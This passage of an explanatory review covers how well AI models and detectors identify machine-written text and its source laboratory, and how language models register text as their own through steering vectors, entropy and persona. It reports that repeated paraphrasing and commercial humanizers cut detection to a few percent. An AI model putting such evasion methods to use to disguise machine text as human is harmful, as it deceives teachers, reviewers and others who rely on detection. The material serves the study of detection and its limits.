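Fable, Opus and Argon could tell almost perfectly which of the three largest laboratories a text came from. Opus was also right 98.2% of the time on opinion pieces in seven languages other than English.

The high figures for those laboratories partly reflect how often the models named them. Fable was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI", because it also credited these two with many texts from smaller laboratories. When it named one of the other eight laboratories, it was right 79% of the time. Its "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" answers would be much more reliable in a collection where most AI texts came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

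Fable and Opus were much worse at naming the exact model that wrote a text than at naming the laboratory that made it. Of the 34 writing models, three came out before the middle of 2025 and 24 came out in 2026. Fable named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three older models, and Opus for about half. For the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models, Fable named the exact model once and Opus never did. Both usually named an older model from the same laboratory.

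Sol was among the best at separating human from machine prose, but far weaker than the other leading models at telling one company's writing from another's. It answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text and named Google for only 32.1% of Google's texts. The amount of reasoning can't explain the gap, since Fable, Opus, Argon and Sol all ran at the same medium setting. DeepSeek was right for 11.1% of the texts, less than the roughly 15% it would have gotten right by naming Google every time.

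The explanations suggest what the successful models looked for, although an explanation may not match what actually produced the answer. According to Fable, Opus and Argon, GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly, and Gemini piles up adjectives and invents sources in news stories. They also said that GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes straight and curly quotation marks. Anyone could edit out these punctuation habits. The study didn't test how accurate the models would be without them, but it cites earlier work in which attribution failed once researchers controlled for surface cues.

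### Texts mistaken for Claude's or GPT's

Many of the mistakes were texts wrongly attributed to Claude. Fable, Opus and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, to Claude. They did the same with texts by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Fable named the right laboratory for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's two previous releases, but for none of those by Kimi K3.

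One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output and the new model picks up some of the other's style. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. The three detectors also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI, which makes Grok, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. A US government advisory accuses MiniMax and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of distilling GPT-5.

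The same mistakes could arise without distillation if a model names a famous laboratory whenever it doesn't recognize the style. Desai and colleagues looked for signs of this in the detectors' explanations. When the detectors attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing, which suggests a default answer. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in which all three detectors cited the dry wit they associate with Claude. They found Claude's traits much less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

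This evidence isn't independent, because a model that has named Claude as the author may then cite traits that fit that answer. But a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts, so a default answer is less likely to be the whole explanation. Resemblance still doesn't prove distillation, and the researchers say only that the results are consistent with the reports.

### Why the studies disagree

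The studies asked different questions, and the score that a model could get without any recognition varied widely.

| Year | Question | Choices | Score without recognition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Which answer is yours? | Two to five answers | 20–50% | Models picked the best answer |
| 2025 | Did you write this? | Yes or no | 90% | 82.1% and 72.3% |
| 2025 | Which model wrote this? | Ten names | 10% | 10.3% and 10.9% |
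| 2026 | Which model wrote this? | No list | Near 0% for the exact model, about 15% for the laboratory | 0–10.7% for the exact model, 11.1–59.9% for the laboratory |

The studies mostly agree that models can't identify the exact model that wrote a text. The 2025 models couldn't pick the author from a list, and the 2026 models couldn't name a recent author without a list. The striking successes all came from identifying the laboratory that made the author, which only the 2026 study scored in full.

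But the easier question can't be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues' list had three GPT models and one Claude model, and each had written a tenth of the texts. A model that could tell Claude's writing from GPT's, but couldn't tell the three GPT models apart, would be right on all of Claude's texts and on a third of GPT's, whichever GPT model it named. Those alone make up 20% of all the texts. The average score was about half that, so the models of 2025 mostly couldn't tell even these two companies' writing apart. In a small preliminary experiment, asking only for the model family didn't help them either.

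The newer models are better at recognizing AI prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-5, which was included in the 2025 study, judged the origin of the prose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 92% for Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, performance on this sample had a correlation of 0.94 with a general measure of capability.

The long prompt of 2026 probably accounts for little of this improvement. When Desai and colleagues asked Sol only a bare question about who wrote the prose, it was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% with the long prompt. The long prompt helped much more on the question of who had the ideas, cutting false accusations of human authors from 22.9% to 2.2%. Nobody has tested the long prompt on the 2025 models for attribution, so it might have improved their answers.

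Models still tend to attribute texts to a few famous models. In 2025 they named GPT or Claude almost every time, and Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still answer in much the same way. Even Fable names OpenAI or Anthropic for many texts it can't identify. But the best models now recognize texts that come from the largest laboratories.

None of the 2026 questions was "Did you write this?", so the yes/no results of 2025 still await a direct test on newer models.

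### A model's own output and its relatives'

A model with special knowledge of its own writing should do best on texts from its own laboratory. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models in the 2026 study named the right laboratory.

| Model asked | Anthropic's texts | OpenAI's texts | Google's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
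| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.7 | 100 | 94.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.2 | 82.7 | 32.1 |

Fable, Opus and Argon did slightly worse on their own laboratory's texts than on those from the other two laboratories. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't name DeepSeek for any of its laboratory's 150 texts. Only Sol did best on its own laboratory's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" almost every time, so its 82.7% may reflect a tendency to give those answers more than an ability to recognize the texts.

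Opus 5.5 and Argon, a Google model, identified the developer of their own texts less reliably than other models did. Opus named Anthropic for only 83.8% of the texts it had written, compared with at least 98.7% for each of the three other Claude models in the test. Fable named Anthropic for 97.3% of Opus's texts, and Argon did so for 95.9%. Argon named Google for about 87% of its own texts, while Opus named Google for 98.7% of them.

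A likely reason is that models learn authors' styles from examples in their training data. When Anthropic trained Opus 5.5, the web contained a great deal of text by earlier Claude models, much of it probably labeled as such, but none by Opus 5.5 itself, which didn't exist yet. Opus 5.5 could therefore learn how Claude models write, but its own texts would look like the work of an unfamiliar Claude model. This would explain why models name an older model from the right laboratory, and why their success with an exact name depends heavily on how long that model has been public. It would also fit the weaker results for the eight smaller laboratories, whose models have a smaller share of the market.

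Tests on human authors also suggest that the models recognize a new text by comparing it with what they learned about the author elsewhere. With nearly the same prompt, Fable named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The authorship of those reviews had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorized it. Desai and colleagues also asked Fable to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it found the username for 2% of comments by people with no other activity in the forum over the past year, and for 69% of comments by those with more than 500 posts.

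But a model can identify the company behind a text without having trained on writing from the specific model that produced it. Fable recognized Opus 5.5's texts as Anthropic's, even though Fable's training data ended in June 2026, three months before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Models also train on their own writing during reinforcement learning, but this text usually isn't labeled with the author's name, so it may teach a model how to write without teaching it to connect that writing with a name such as "Claude Opus 5.5".

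Some of the failures may therefore occur because models don't know the right name rather than because they can't recognize the style. Without a list, a model can hardly answer "Claude Opus 5.5" if that name never appeared in its training data, however distinctive the writing is. A list of names didn't help the models of 2025, but it didn't describe how each candidate writes. Neither they nor the models of 2026 received labeled samples of each candidate's writing, including their own, which would have shown which problem caused the failures.

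## How well text detection survives rewriting, new models and unfamiliar writers

The best detectors of 2026 rarely flag text that a person wrote unaided, and they catch nearly all unedited chatbot text. They may catch almost none of that chatbot text after software has rewritten it. Human writing that a model has polished is a harder case because people disagree on whether a detector should flag it.

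### A ceiling on every detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, expressed this limit using the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ_x |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|

where P_A(x) is the probability that the machine produces the text x, P_H(x) is the probability that a person does, and the sum runs over all possible texts. Suppose only three texts were possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for people and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the machine. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so TV is 0.3. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

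At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.595, not much better than guessing. A detector needs an even larger TV, at least 0.89, to catch 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text.

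The theorem doesn't establish whether detection will get harder. To argue that it will, Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models come closer to human writing, but their evidence was weak. They trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, and they compared four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting its vocabulary into just five groups so that they could estimate the distance between its output and the text it imitated. In both tests, larger models came closer to the text they imitated.

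Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance grows with the amount of text. For n independent passages from the same source,

TV_n = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

where I measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart, and o(n) is a remainder that matters less and less as n grows. In their theorem, the number of passages needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number.

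Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a chatbot's paragraphs and 45% of a person's, and nothing else differs. For one paragraph, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a detector that checks for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. In 100 independent paragraphs by the same writer, the phrase appears in about 55 if the writer is the chatbot and 45 if it is the person, give or take 5, so a detector that counts these paragraphs has an AUROC of about 0.92.

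Chakraborty and colleagues were considering social media accounts, where a detector may have hundreds of posts to examine. A teacher usually has one essay, and its paragraphs aren't independent samples. *Who Wrote This?* finds no contradiction between the two results, since one concerns sources that become more alike and the other concerns how much evidence a remaining difference can provide. It also notes that neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution. We can infer little about how much a lawyer's writing differs from a chatbot's by measuring how much a novelist's does.

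### How far newer models are from human writing

The detection results of 2026 test the assumption about better models, not the theorem. A detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed TV, so that difference sets a minimum for TV. Gemini 4 Carbon, which matched Pangram in the study by Desai and colleagues, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts with almost no false alarms, so TV on that collection must be about 0.97 or more. Years of better models evidently haven't made chatbots' ordinary output hard to distinguish from human writing, although the result doesn't cover text deliberately made to look human.

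Post-training may be the reason. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, usually judged text from base models to be human. The detectors didn't usually do so for text from the same models after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. A base model learns to imitate its training text, much of which people wrote, so it fits Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption better than a chatbot does.

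Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. None missed more than 0.7% of AI texts from simple prompts, but detection rates fell when the models imitated a specific author's style, according to The Decoder.

New versions of a chatbot are less of a problem, at least for detectors trained on recent models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected texts of 90 to 220 words from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained five detectors on human texts and texts from the oldest version in each family. All five had an AUROC of at least 99.8 out of 100 on the three newer versions. Binoculars, which has no training stage, scored only 71.1 on the oldest versions and 62.6 on the newer ones. Its good results on models from 2022 and 2023 therefore don't extend to current chatbots.

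### Paraphrased and "humanized" text

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested the detectors of the time on text that a machine had paraphrased repeatedly. They used news passages of about 300 tokens generated by OPT, an early family of open models. A developer can watermark text by making the generator favor certain words. Repeated paraphrasing cut detection of watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Human raters thought most of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

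In 2024, the RAID benchmark included altered texts in a large public test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that RAID's AI texts come from models that are now old. RAID's human texts are also no longer difficult for commercial tools. When the study sampled 200 of them, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated.

The effect of rewriting depends heavily on what does the rewriting. Perrone and Romano had four small open models write texts and then rewrite their own output. The rewriting reduced detection by only 10 to 13 percentage points for the two best detectors. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model never lowered a detector's AUROC, apparently because the second model added detectable traces of its own. Yet one detector caught only 67.5% of AI texts in the rewriting tests, down from 99.5%. Many of the rewritten texts still scored higher than human ones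 but fell below the fixed threshold.

Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to pass as human, hurt detection much more. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) started with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one from the article alone, then ran everything through one humanizer. The table shows their results for the 2013–2015 papers, which are too old to have been written with a chatbot, beside the earlier tests.

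| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing | OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 1% | 100% | 60% |
| Perrone and Romano, rewriting by the same model | Fast-DetectGPT | 1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| Perrone and Romano, rewriting by the same model | Binoculars | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Karr and colleagues, humanizer | Pangram 3.2 | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
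| Karr and colleagues, humanizer | GPTZero | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |

Karr and colleagues' starting figures are low because they include lightly rewritten human abstracts. Pangram caught 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone. The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still scientifically correct. The humanizer also made the texts about a quarter longer, so evading detection may have lowered their quality.

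The results probably depend on the versions of both the detector and the humanizer. The Decoder, covering a 2025 comparison of detectors, described GPTZero and Originality.ai as vulnerable to humanizers and rated Pangram clearly better. A year later, a humanizer evaded Pangram too. Pangram has since released version 4.1, which may do better.

Rewriting can also make human text look machine-made. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, then altered those texts. After paraphrasing, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Inserting invisible characters between letters raised the rate for Binoculars to 62% but had no such effect on a RoBERTa classifier. A threshold set on unaltered text may therefore produce many more false positives on the text people actually submit.

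### False accusations by group of writer

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. *Who Wrote This?* reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. Liang's 2025 thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

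The detectors were reacting to plain wording. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, since a writer with a limited vocabulary is easier to predict. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its tool treated non-native writers differently only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports this reply and notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI writing.

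Later tests have found far lower error rates for commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source tools flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, according to BFI's 2025 brief on the study. Chicago Booth reported that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. These comparisons are by type and length of text, so they don't show whether non-native writers are at a disadvantage.

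Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested that more directly, using several years of applications to an American master's program, including three admissions cycles from before chatbots were in common use. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of those earlier applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken a language test, so there was nothing like the gap of 2023. But with so few errors, a small difference between groups would be hard to see, and applicants to a competitive program may write more fluent English than the average test-taker.

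Many free detectors still mistake human writing by non-native speakers for AI-generated text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them at default settings on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. A rate of 100% mostly shows that the threshold is wrong for academic prose. Since the study had no manuscripts by native speakers, it can't show how much of the error is due to the writers' background.

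Each manuscript also existed in a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected, and the effect of these corrections depended on the detector. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Differences between fields are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 26.6% of Karr and colleagues' unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but only 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues warn of uneven treatment and note that abstracts with longer, more academic words tend to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of the 2013–2015 abstracts in any of the four fields, so theology's usual style can't fully explain the difference, and some of the recent authors probably used AI.

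Detectors can also miss AI text in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of these texts, and an open detector caught 36.3%. Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while the open detector flagged 1,593.

### When a model edits a person's text

Perrone and Romano also had the four models rewrite human texts. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT detected 30.8% of these rewrites and Binoculars 15.1%, far less than for AI text that a model had rewritten. The amount of rewriting also varied, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap. The low rates are a failure if the detectors are meant to identify who chose the words, but not if they are meant to identify who had the ideas.

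Karr and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with more sensitive detectors. When Gemini rewrote older abstracts given only the abstract, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the results and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. For recent abstracts, the figures were 80.1% and 48.5%. Karr and colleagues count these flags both as correct detections of AI wording and as possible false accusations against people who wrote their own papers. They call the edits light, but they asked Gemini for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes beyond fixing grammar.

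The comparison with the humanizer is still troubling for schools because a student who openly uses a chatbot to improve a draft is more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguises it.

A cutoff τ, the smallest share of AI-written words that makes a document count as AI, can make the disagreement explicit. Perrone and Romano take it from Dycke and colleagues, who recorded people writing with a language model. If a model wrote 100 words of a 1,000-word essay, the essay is AI-written at τ = 0.05 and human at τ = 0.5. Many benchmarks have no stated cutoff. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, and the text still counted as AI-written. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on such texts.

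Tools with a "mixed" category don't remove the problem. On Isley and colleagues' older essays, counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold. An institution that wants to catch partial use must accept more false accusations. An institution that allows partial use also has trouble enforcing its policy, as the title of *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) states.

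### Attribution to models absent from training

A newer model version barely affected how well Ko and colleagues' detectors recognized machine-written text, but it greatly affected how well they identified the model's family.

Their attribution method, ATLAS, starts from one pretrained language model and trains a small add-on for each family. The Claude add-on, for example, makes the model better at predicting Claude's words. ATLAS then assigns a text to the family whose add-on predicts it best.

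A plain average of log probabilities would let a few odd words decide the result. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.2 with the Claude add-on and 0.0002 with the GPT one. That word favors Claude by ln 1,000, or 6.9, as much as 69 words that each favor GPT by 0.1. ATLAS therefore compares the families one word at a time using

min(1, p_k / p_j)

where p_k is the word's probability under family k and p_j is its probability under a rival. For the name, Claude gets 1 and GPT gets 0.001, and now about 11 of the other words are enough to outweigh it. In one test on newer versions, this change raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8%.

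The table shows accuracy in percent. With five families, guessing would give 20.

| Texts tested | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| New kinds of writing | 98.0 | 95.3 |
| Newer versions | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.3 |

A near-perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of how a method will do after the next chatbot release. New versions seem to keep the features that distinguish chatbots from people but change those that distinguish one chatbot family from another.

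All of these tests assume that the true family is on the list. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues had ATLAS choose GPT, Claude or Gemini, or reject all three. It assigned 85.2% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude, and it rejected all three families for at most 0.4% of the texts by Kimi and six other recent models. ATLAS may well have found a real resemblance to Claude, but the closest family on a short list didn't necessarily write the text. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 could name any laboratory, and it usually credited Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot.

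Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar models even when the texts are as long as books. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words, then left one model at a time out of the training data. On books by the missing model, the performance of strong existing methods fell by as much as 70%, and by up to 90% when they had only three to five training books per model. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that longer texts make two sources easier to tell apart, but their best detector uses the probability of the text under each source. A classifier doesn't have that information for a model missing from its training data.

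## How a language model registers text as its own

A language model can have several kinds of evidence that it wrote a text. The style may resemble its own, the words may be ones it would have predicted, and the conversation may present the text as the model's turn. If it wrote the text earlier in the same conversation, it may still have access to the activations that preceded and shaped the text. Experiments have found signs that models use all of these. Research on the mechanisms requires access to activations, so most of it has used open models that were much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

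### A vector that changes claims of authorship

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compared a chat model with the base model it came from. Each model summarized articles or continued passages that people had begun. It was then shown single texts, some its own and some by people, and asked whether it had written them. A trial counted as correct if the probability of "Yes" was higher for the model's text than for the matching human one, so a general reluctance to claim authorship did not affect the score. The chat model was correct 52% to 66% of the time across four sets of texts, and was no better than chance on one set. The base model was correct 48% to 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues consider the paper's result only slightly better than chance.

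When the chat model compared two texts side by side, it could also pick its own over those of other AI models, but mostly because its own were longer. Trimming all texts to the same length eliminated or severely weakened this ability, but the model could still tell its own texts from human ones. The base model also used length, but it classified the longer text as someone else's. The chat model apparently learned something about its own output during post-training.

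To find out how the chat model reached its answers, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that it had judged correctly. They averaged the activations for its own texts and for the human ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed directions tied to particular answer words. They then added the resulting vector v to the activations while the model was answering:

h̃ = h + αv

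When the researchers added the vector with α between 3 and 6 at layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the network, the model claimed every text as its own. It denied writing any text, even its own, when they subtracted the vector instead. Deleting the vector's direction from the activations cut the share of texts that the model claimed from about 50% to under 30% and had no effect on unrelated questions, so the model does seem to use this direction. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text that the model was judging also changed its answers, including its choice between two texts.

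Adding the vector changes how readily a model claims a text as its own. It doesn't make the model better at recognizing its writing, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Surgery* (2025). With the vector added, Llama claimed a news report about election lawsuits. Without any intervention, the texts that scored highest along the vector were cheerful and conversational, and those that scored lowest were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore measure how closely a text resembles the kind of writing post-training encourages.

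The model didn't simply pick the more predictable text as its own. In the task of continuing a passage, choosing the text with lower perplexity would have identified the model's own text in 99% of pairs. But the model's choices had a correlation of at most 0.16 with perplexity.

### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

A model's predictions depend on who wrote the text it is reading, even when nobody asks about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each one then read all the answers, and the researchers averaged the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had written more predictable text than the others, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's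 answers.

In the study, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from elsewhere. The ratio was far larger in some comparisons. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but those also differ in subject and format. When the questions and format were the same, the advantage on a model's own text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters. It shrank with model size and nearly disappeared at about 2 billion. The three- to fourfold difference appeared at all sizes, so authorship can't be its only cause.

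Chat formatting probably matters too. Llama's entropy on a text was lower when the researchers put the text in the Assistant's turn than when they put it in the user's turn or used no chat format. (The Assistant is the helpful character whose replies are shaped by post-training.) In all three formats, Llama's entropy was lowest on its own text, and the gap between its own text and other text was largest in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the chat version's text as on other models' text.

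OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has public checkpoints from each stage of training, so Asvin G. and Lindsey could check when the effect appears. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on the five models' text.

| Checkpoint | In the Assistant's turn | In the user's turn or with no chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same |
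| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, and preference training teaches it to favor the better of two replies. Neither requires training the model on text as it generates it, yet together they were enough to produce the effect in every format. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the Assistant's replies makes the model more confident in that role, so its own replies contain few surprising words, which lowers its entropy further.

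### How surprise affects the next prediction

The surprise of a token is

S = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token before it appeared. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Entropy is the average surprise that the model's own probabilities imply. When a model samples from those probabilities, the surprise it meets therefore matches its entropy on average. Text by another author usually brings more surprise.

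To measure the effect, the researchers kept a context fixed, added one token, and recorded how the entropy changed from H to H′. They tried tokens ranging from the most likely to fairly unlikely ones, and the results roughly fit

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in all settings, but β was strongly negative in the chat format and near zero elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a is 0.1, β is −0.3 and H is 1 nat. A token with the expected surprise of 1 nat lowers the entropy to 0.7, while one with a surprise of 5 raises it to 1.1. In a chat, a model therefore becomes more certain with each token unless the token is much more surprising than expected, which happens less often in the model's own text.

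Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in Llama's activations that track surprise. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them toward low surprise lowered it, so this representation affects the output. Llama's activations also represent the entropy itself, but pushing them across the full range of that representation changed the actual entropy by only about 0.04 nats in a chat.

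A model that becomes more certain after predictable words could show the whole effect without representing who wrote them. But in the same chat format, the directions that track surprise and entropy on Llama's own replies were almost at right angles to those on replies by a small Qwen model, which hints that more than predictability is involved. That Qwen model was much weaker than Llama, though, so the difference might reflect the quality or style of the replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open how a model determines that a text is its own.

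### Own writing or the Assistant's voice

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion to the entropy study, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one text at a time and asked who had written it. Most of the texts were one-sentence summaries of news articles. Llama had written some of them in its default role as the Assistant and others when instructed to be, for example, a pirate. The table gives the average probability that the default Assistant assigned to the answer "Me".

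| Source of the text | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|
| Llama as the Assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| Llama as a librarian | 0.89 |
| Llama as a pirate | 0.05 |
| People | Near 0 (0.16 in another sample) |
| Famous texts, such as Shakespeare | Near 0 |
| Llama's base model | About as high as for its own |
| Off-policy text from a chat model | About as high as for its own |

Llama's answers fit better with a test of whether the text sounds like the Assistant than with recognition of everything it had written. If it were recognizing all its own writing, it would identify the pirate's summaries as its own, but not the base model's. G. accepts much of this, calling the ability "really Assistant-recognition". The sample is small, with about 30 summaries for each source.

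The entropy results are more specific, since each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own text even when the other texts were by similar assistants. Some models can also use such differences in their answers. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, models had to pick their own text from pairs, and they did better against weaker models, partly because they tended to claim the text that seemed better. The study also estimated each model's accuracy against a model with the same public rating. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 configurations, and for 17 of those the margin of error excluded chance. When the models judged single texts placed in the Assistant's turn, every estimate was within five percentage points of chance. So a few models seem to recognize more than quality and a general assistant style, but their accuracy depends heavily on the test format.

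### Comparing two explanations of a text

To study how role affects these judgments, G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters, then judge them as each of those characters and as the Assistant. On average, each character claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.78, and no other character claimed them more readily. But claims between two characters were often unequal. As a pirate, Llama claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Resemblance alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

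For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was how much lower the character's entropy on the text was than the Assistant's. G. interprets this as a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two explanations predict the same evidence:

score = ln q_e(x) − ln q_A(x)

Here q_e(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text x in the role of character e, and q_A(x) is the probability it gives in its default role. Suppose a sentence has a probability of e^−20 for the pirate and e^−35 for the Assistant. The score is 15, which strongly favors the pirate as the author. A famous quotation might have a probability of e^−3 for both. It is far more predictable than the first sentence, but its score is 0, which gives no reason to think the pirate wrote it.

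Quotations also show that low surprise can't be the only basis for Llama's answers. Llama has very low entropy on texts it has memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it answers that it didn't write them.

The likelihood ratio doesn't fully solve this problem. The default Assistant denied writing the quotations, but when the Assistant is the judge, the formula compares it with itself and always gives 0. G. tried comparing with the base model instead, which did no better than most other candidates. A simpler explanation may be that Llama has learned who wrote the Declaration of Independence. G. found that Llama can also name famous authors from short passages, and that the two abilities seem to rely on some of the same layers and token positions.

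The evidence for the likelihood ratio is correlational, and G. calls the interpretation speculative. The Assistant was among the three best of 23 points of comparison for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but ranked between 15th and 22nd for characters similar to it. When G. used the pattern to predict the claims of a character left out of the analysis, the predictions correlated at 0.47 with Llama's actual answers.

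G. also steered Llama along a direction related to entropy. This moved the probability of "Me" from 0.99 down to 0.05, for human summaries as well as Llama's own. Most of the effect came from changing the tokens before the summary. When G. changed only the summary's tokens, Llama never answered "Me" for a human text, and steering either way made it less likely to answer "Me" for its own. Like the 2024 vector, this direction seems to affect how readily the model answers "Me" more than how well it recognizes its own text.

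### The label on the turn

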